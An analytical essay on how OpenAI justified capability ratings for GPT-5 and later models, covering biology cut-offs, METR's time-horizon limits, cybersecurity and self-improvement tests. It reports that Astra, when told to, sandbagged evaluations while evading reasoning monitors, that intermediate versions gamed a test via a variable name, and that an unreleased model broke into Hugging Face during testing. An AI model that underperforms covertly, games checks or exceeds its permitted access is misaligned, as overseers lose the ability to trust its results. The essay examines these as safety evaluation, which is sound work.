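On capture-the-flag challenges, gpt-5-thinking did about as well as o3. OpenAI had expanded Cyber Range, its test on simulated networks, from two scenarios to five, and ran each one 30 times. gpt-5-thinking completed none of them without help. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini completed the easier of the two original scenarios without help in 2 of 30 attempts and, when given a rough plan, became the first model to complete the online retailer scenario.

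In April, OpenAI had supported its finding on o3 by noting that no model could finish either scenario unaided. When a model then finished one, OpenAI explained that the scenario needed only a little goal-directed behavior and no great depth of skill. The explanation is believable because OpenAI had called this scenario unrealistic from the start, but it came after the result. Two successes in 30 attempts also give roughly a 56% chance of at least one success in twelve attempts, the number OpenAI allows in its main measure.

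OpenAI suggested that the mini version did better than gpt-5-thinking because the larger model's runs were typically shorter. This is a bit worrying, because gpt-5-thinking may have scored lower by stopping early, and better elicitation might have raised its score. Mowshowitz accepted the rating but found OpenAI remarkably uncurious about the difference.

Outside testing was more reassuring. Pattern Labs reported that gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It did better than o3 and made progress on some of the hard challenges. Pattern Labs still concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

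For AI self-improvement, OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking improved modestly on all its tests but did not meet "our High thresholds", which it did not publish. For the most informative test, which was new, OpenAI collected 20 real problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, and asked models to work out the cause from the code and records. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, at 2%. Readers can accept that as a failure without a published threshold, as they could GPT-4o's 0% on autonomy tasks a year earlier.

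### METR's limits for GPT-5

METR, which tested gpt-5-thinking for three weeks before release, also had to decide whether a model was safely below a dangerous level, and it defined that level more explicitly. It looked at whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, copy itself and survive independently of people, or mislead its evaluators and sabotage research. It judged all of these unlikely and expected them to remain so after a further improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

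METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For gpt-5-thinking it was about 2 hours and 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its reasoning, METR would start to worry at a time horizon of around 40 hours, or about 8 hours if measured at an 80% success rate. METR would also worry about other signs, such as reasoning that people could not read.

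METR published those figures together with its result, so readers can't confirm that it chose them before the tests. That hardly matters here, because 40 hours is almost nine times the top of the confidence interval. The figures were also useful for judging later models. Going from 2.25 hours to 40 requires a little over four doublings. METR has measured two rates of growth, and this would take about 29 months at one doubling every seven months, or 17 months at one every four. Nobody outside OpenAI could make a similar estimate for its High threshold in biology.

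METR explained the reasoning behind its limits in its November evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It argued that a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision. In at least some areas, reading and correcting code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a researcher who has to check everything can't work ten times faster. METR projected that OpenAI's models would stay under a time horizon of 20 hours for the next six months if trends held, and it considered even 20 hours too short to pose the dangers it was studying.

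The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair, because software tasks can be measured by the time a person needs, while help with biology has no such natural unit. METR's conclusions also relied partly on OpenAI's own statements. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says a new checklist of assurances from OpenAI made its results more trustworthy. The assurances included that OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no techniques that would drastically improve performance. METR did not verify the similar statements it received for the November evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on that evaluation.

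METR also pointed out that any test run just before release can come too late, because the dangers METR studied can arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally or if someone steals the weights. If METR had found that gpt-5-thinking posed those risks, the best time to address them would already have passed.

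## How OpenAI justified its ratings after GPT-5

OpenAI extended its biology precaution to cybersecurity within months. In December 2025 it began assuming that new models could pose a high cybersecurity risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025). In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI wrote that it expected any frontier model in the industry could become useful for cyber misuse. It also promised a Frontier Risk Council of outside security specialists, whose advice would feed into its tests. According to the website AI Productivity, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from February 2026, safeguards for High cybersecurity ability, then extended them to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with such protections.

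Test scores can't disprove an assumption about models that don't exist yet. In August 2026, OpenAI started publishing cut-offs, so readers could again tell which results would change a rating.

### Numbers for biology

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. It published the cut-off for each of its four biology tests for High, along with the source of the number. It did the same four weeks later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the next flagship.

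| Test | Cut-off for High | Source of the cut-off | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of experts (estimate) | Above | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 80th percentile of experts | 44.1% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Expert consensus | Above, counting refusals as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
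| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of experts | Above | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Both models crossed three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat them as High. Stating the cut-offs gave Righetti and Stein-Perlman most of what they had asked for. Readers can see that a model scoring 25% on the virology test would have been below the cut-off, and can argue about whether the cut-off is in the right place.

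OpenAI also disclosed a rule for combining tests, but only when explaining why it had skipped one. The August models had already fallen below the cut-off on two of the three tests for Critical, the next level up, so under the "currently applicable majority rule" the third could not change the outcome. If, as in the earlier invented example, the tests are independent and dangerous models cross each cut-off 95% of the time and harmless ones 40%, requiring three crossings out of four catches 98.6% of dangerous models and flags 18% of harmless ones. Requiring only one crossing would flag 87% of the harmless ones, so a majority rule is a sensible compromise.

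The cut-offs also allow a rough check on the 2025 ratings. In results published at the time, o3 scored above 31% on the harder version of the virology test, below 54% on ProtocolQA and below 80% on Gryphon's test. It could therefore have crossed at most two of the four cut-offs, whatever it scored on TroubleshootingBench. The same is true of gpt-5-thinking. The August 2026 rule therefore supports OpenAI's finding that o3 was below High. It would also have put GPT-5 below High, although OpenAI treated that model as High. OpenAI has not confirmed that it used these cut-offs in 2025.

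The results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile of experts on Gryphon's test, as it did on the other three tests, the cut-off would have been 63% and even GPT-4o would have crossed it. In 2025, OpenAI described 54% on ProtocolQA as the expert consensus. It now describes the same number as the 80th percentile, without explaining the change. If the cut-off had been the median expert's score of 42%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it.

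### When refusals count as right answers

Astra got 38 of the 60 questions on Gryphon's test right, well below the cut-off. OpenAI then counted 16 refused or partly withheld answers as correct, which raised Astra's score to 54, or 90%. Without that adjustment, Astra would have crossed two of the four cut-offs, which is not a majority.

OpenAI says it can't tell whether a model that refuses a question knows the answer, so it assumes the model does. It calls the resulting score a conservative upper bound. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from the total. By that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or about 86%, on Gryphon's test and still cross the threshold.

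Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman had also been asking for an upper bound, though OpenAI did not use the term consistently. In the introduction to the August card, it wrote that it tests models at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities", but in the Preparedness section it wrote that its evaluations are "a lower bound". Counting refusals as successes corrects for one way a score can be too low, but not for poor prompting or a lack of extra training on the task.

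Astra scored about two and a half times as high as the average expert virologist on the virology test, but on ProtocolQA it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol and about as well as the median expert. OpenAI suspects that the other two tests are saturated and may retire them. If it does, Astra will be above the cut-off on one remaining test and below it on the other, a tie that a majority rule can't settle.

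OpenAI still used the word "precautionarily" for Astra's biology rating, but added that further laboratory studies of whether the model helps people "may ultimately change this conclusion". This was the first time since the precaution began that OpenAI had named a kind of evidence that could lift it. OpenAI did not say how large such a study would need to be or what result would be enough.

### Provisional lines for Critical

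Unlike the GPT-5 card, the 2026 cards include biology tests for the Critical rating. They measure whether a model can predict or design the results of biological experiments, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for the ability to develop a new threat. For Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three earlier tests and added a fourth. Where it had trained the public model to refuse, it also tested a helpful-only version, and the better of the two results is below.

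| Test for Critical | Cut-off | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid Co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four cut-offs, mostly by a wide margin. OpenAI acknowledged that setting the cut-offs was difficult. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the numbers. Readers will at least be able to see those changes, whereas the 2025 thresholds were unpublished.

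OpenAI designed one of the retired tests so that the model would not know how many of the five options were correct, but some intermediate versions of Astra inferred the number from a variable name in the test environment. Astra itself scored 0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Both scores are below the old 30% cut-off, but they need scrutiny, because a test on which a much stronger model gets nothing right may not measure what OpenAI intended.

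### Critical in cybersecurity, decided without a number

OpenAI bases its cybersecurity ratings on thresholds that it mentions but does not state in its text. In the August card, it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the High threshold on capture-the-flag challenges, with 97%, and on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting known types of flaws in web applications. GPT-5.6 Luna exceeded the threshold only on the capture-the-flag challenges, but OpenAI treated it as High too, so exceeding one of the two thresholds was apparently enough in this case.

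OpenAI argued more briefly that both were below Critical, because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions, which it had also found to be below Critical. A day after that card, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described the doubts about Astra that led to OpenAI's first Critical rating. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

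A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's main evidence on Astra came from tests in which experts gave the model a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

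Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited those failures, and the fact that two systems are not "many", to rate the model High. To its credit, it rated the model Critical instead. But readers can't reconstruct that decision from a cut-off, because the Astra card has none for this category. OpenAI had listed a single test for Critical in August and had retired it by September.

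### Self-improvement, where OpenAI still has to show a model falls short

AI self-improvement is the only category in which OpenAI rated every model discussed so far below High. Under Version 2, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests on the August models. It reasoned that GPT-5.6 Sol performed much like the July version on several general measures of ability, and that the July version was below High. That is reasonable for an update a few weeks apart, but OpenAI had warned about this kind of model-to-model comparison when it released ChatGPT agent.

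With Astra it ran five tests:

- **Internal Research Debugging:** 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%.
- **KernelGen 1P:** writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips. OpenAI wrote that Astra "performs strongly".
- **NanoGPT:** speeding up the training of a small language model on one graphics chip. The best human solution scores 72.38%, and Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol.
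- **PostTrainBench Lite:** improving an existing small model within five hours.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** 72 machine-learning competition problems, with scores that compare each solution with a pool of strong ones.

These replaced tests that OpenAI no longer trusted, including OPQA, the set of internal problems on which gpt-5-thinking had scored 2%. OpenAI has since found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. The model probably did fail the test, since it got almost nothing right, but its low score was weaker evidence than it looked.

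OpenAI wrote that Astra was still "below our indicative threshold for High capability" on research debugging. It did not give the threshold in the text, and it mentioned no threshold in its discussion of the other four tests. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 bugs out of 41, so reaching the threshold would take at least 33 bugs (about 80%) and could take all 41.

The test had only 41 bugs, so a rough 95% interval around Astra's score runs from 63% to 88%. If the threshold is 95%, Astra is clearly under it. If it is 80% or 85%, the test can't distinguish Astra from a model that has reached it, and the result is close to the "cannot rule out" judgment that led OpenAI to restrict Astra over cybersecurity.

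OpenAI said that Astra solves "only a subset" of bugs that researchers may take hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of 41, but the same phrase would also describe a score of 40. OpenAI argued that the NanoGPT task uses a small training setup and doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a full-scale training run. This is a fair point about the test, and it resembles OpenAI's earlier argument about o1-preview and laboratory skills. But if the setup is too small to show the ability, no score on it would have raised the rating.

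The threshold also concerns the model's effect on researchers, which OpenAI is unusually well placed to measure because it employs them. It could compare how quickly teams finish projects with and without the model, or how quickly they finish them now and in 2024. In its self-improvement assessment of Astra, OpenAI reported only results from the model working on its own. Such a comparison would be messy, since researchers can't easily return to their 2024 habits, but it would match the threshold's definition more closely than a debugging score does.

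### A model that can hide a low score

OpenAI also checked whether its monitors would notice sandbagging, by asking Astra to do badly on purpose.

When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, both models' scores dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On Monorepo-Bench, a coding test, that monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures, and the first layer of OpenAI's deployed monitoring system, which sees everything the model does, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

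The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol, and that it could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

None of this shows that Astra held back on the debugging test. It hid its underperformance effectively only when instructed to. When OpenAI mentioned only that it was monitoring Astra's reasoning, the monitor did about as well as before. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehavior as Sol. But the self-improvement rating is vulnerable to sandbagging. If the unpublished threshold is 33 bugs, a model that could fix 33 would only have to miss one on purpose to stay below it.

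Stein-Perlman's proposed safety buffer would help here, but if OpenAI's threshold already includes one, Astra, at 78%, has presumably used up most of it.

### A framework under revision

OpenAI had reasons to revisit its framework besides the arguments about its ratings. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is the kind of mistake critics feared, since a judgment about the model's abilities determined which protections were in place.

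In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and called for an approach that "extends beyond" it. The main change is that more protections now apply during development. The framework had mostly governed releases, with safeguards during development only for Critical models. For any model at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and testing that involves tools. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were well aligned (behaved as intended).

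OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough to resume the largest run, but it was more precise about alarms. If a monitor flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to stop the activity. Critics wanted the ratings to have a similar structure, with a stated condition, a deadline, and a default for when the evidence is unclear. However, this rule applies to running jobs and doesn't affect whether a model is rated High.

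Version 2 remained in force through these changes. OpenAI used it to rate Astra in September, two weeks after promising to revise it. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices line up with California's frontier AI transparency law and the European Union's AI Act. The new document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in the announcement as "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks.

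On November 18, OpenAI described its protections during research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. A model also has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. These containment rules reduce the damage if a rating turns out to be too low, but they would not reveal the error.

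### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI called this standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigor of older industries, because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody planned for.

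OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI described them as initial and was still working on a framework to codify them, so it had not yet settled what a safety case must contain, including whether the case must list the findings that would invalidate it.

A safety case would have to meet that requirement to be useful in this dispute. For the claim that Astra is below High in self-improvement, it would state the claim, list the five tests and their cut-offs, and then list what could make the argument fail: a score above a certain number, signs that the model was sandbagging, or evidence that OpenAI's researchers had become much faster. Outsiders could then check each item. A document that gave only the evidence in favor would be longer than a system card but no easier to challenge.

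OpenAI's guidelines also differ from its ratings in that they address whether a training run is safe to continue, given how the model behaves and how well the company can contain it, rather than what the model can do. A strong case that a run is safe would make a wrong rating less dangerous, and OpenAI may reasonably think that making this case is a better use of its effort as tests saturate. But the company still uses ratings to decide which safeguards to apply, so the reasons for them matter.

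### Outside views of the newer documents

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. Anthropic led the other five areas and had the highest overall grade. The ranking only compares companies, so critics could still be right that OpenAI leaves out important thresholds, though it may leave out less than its competitors do.

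The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, as Constantin (2026) relates in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. If the report is right, the company reorganized the group that runs these tests weeks before its first Critical rating. The Astra card still gives more detail about biology cut-offs than anything OpenAI published before the team's status was disputed.

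In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors could check whether a model was sandbagging, which outsiders can't do from a system card. OpenAI did not list the capability ratings among the things the assessors will examine.

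OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers adopt common limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org (2026), describes a plan that would require developers to show their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach a new threshold. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached a threshold. It did not specify where the thresholds would be or what a developer would have to show to pass.
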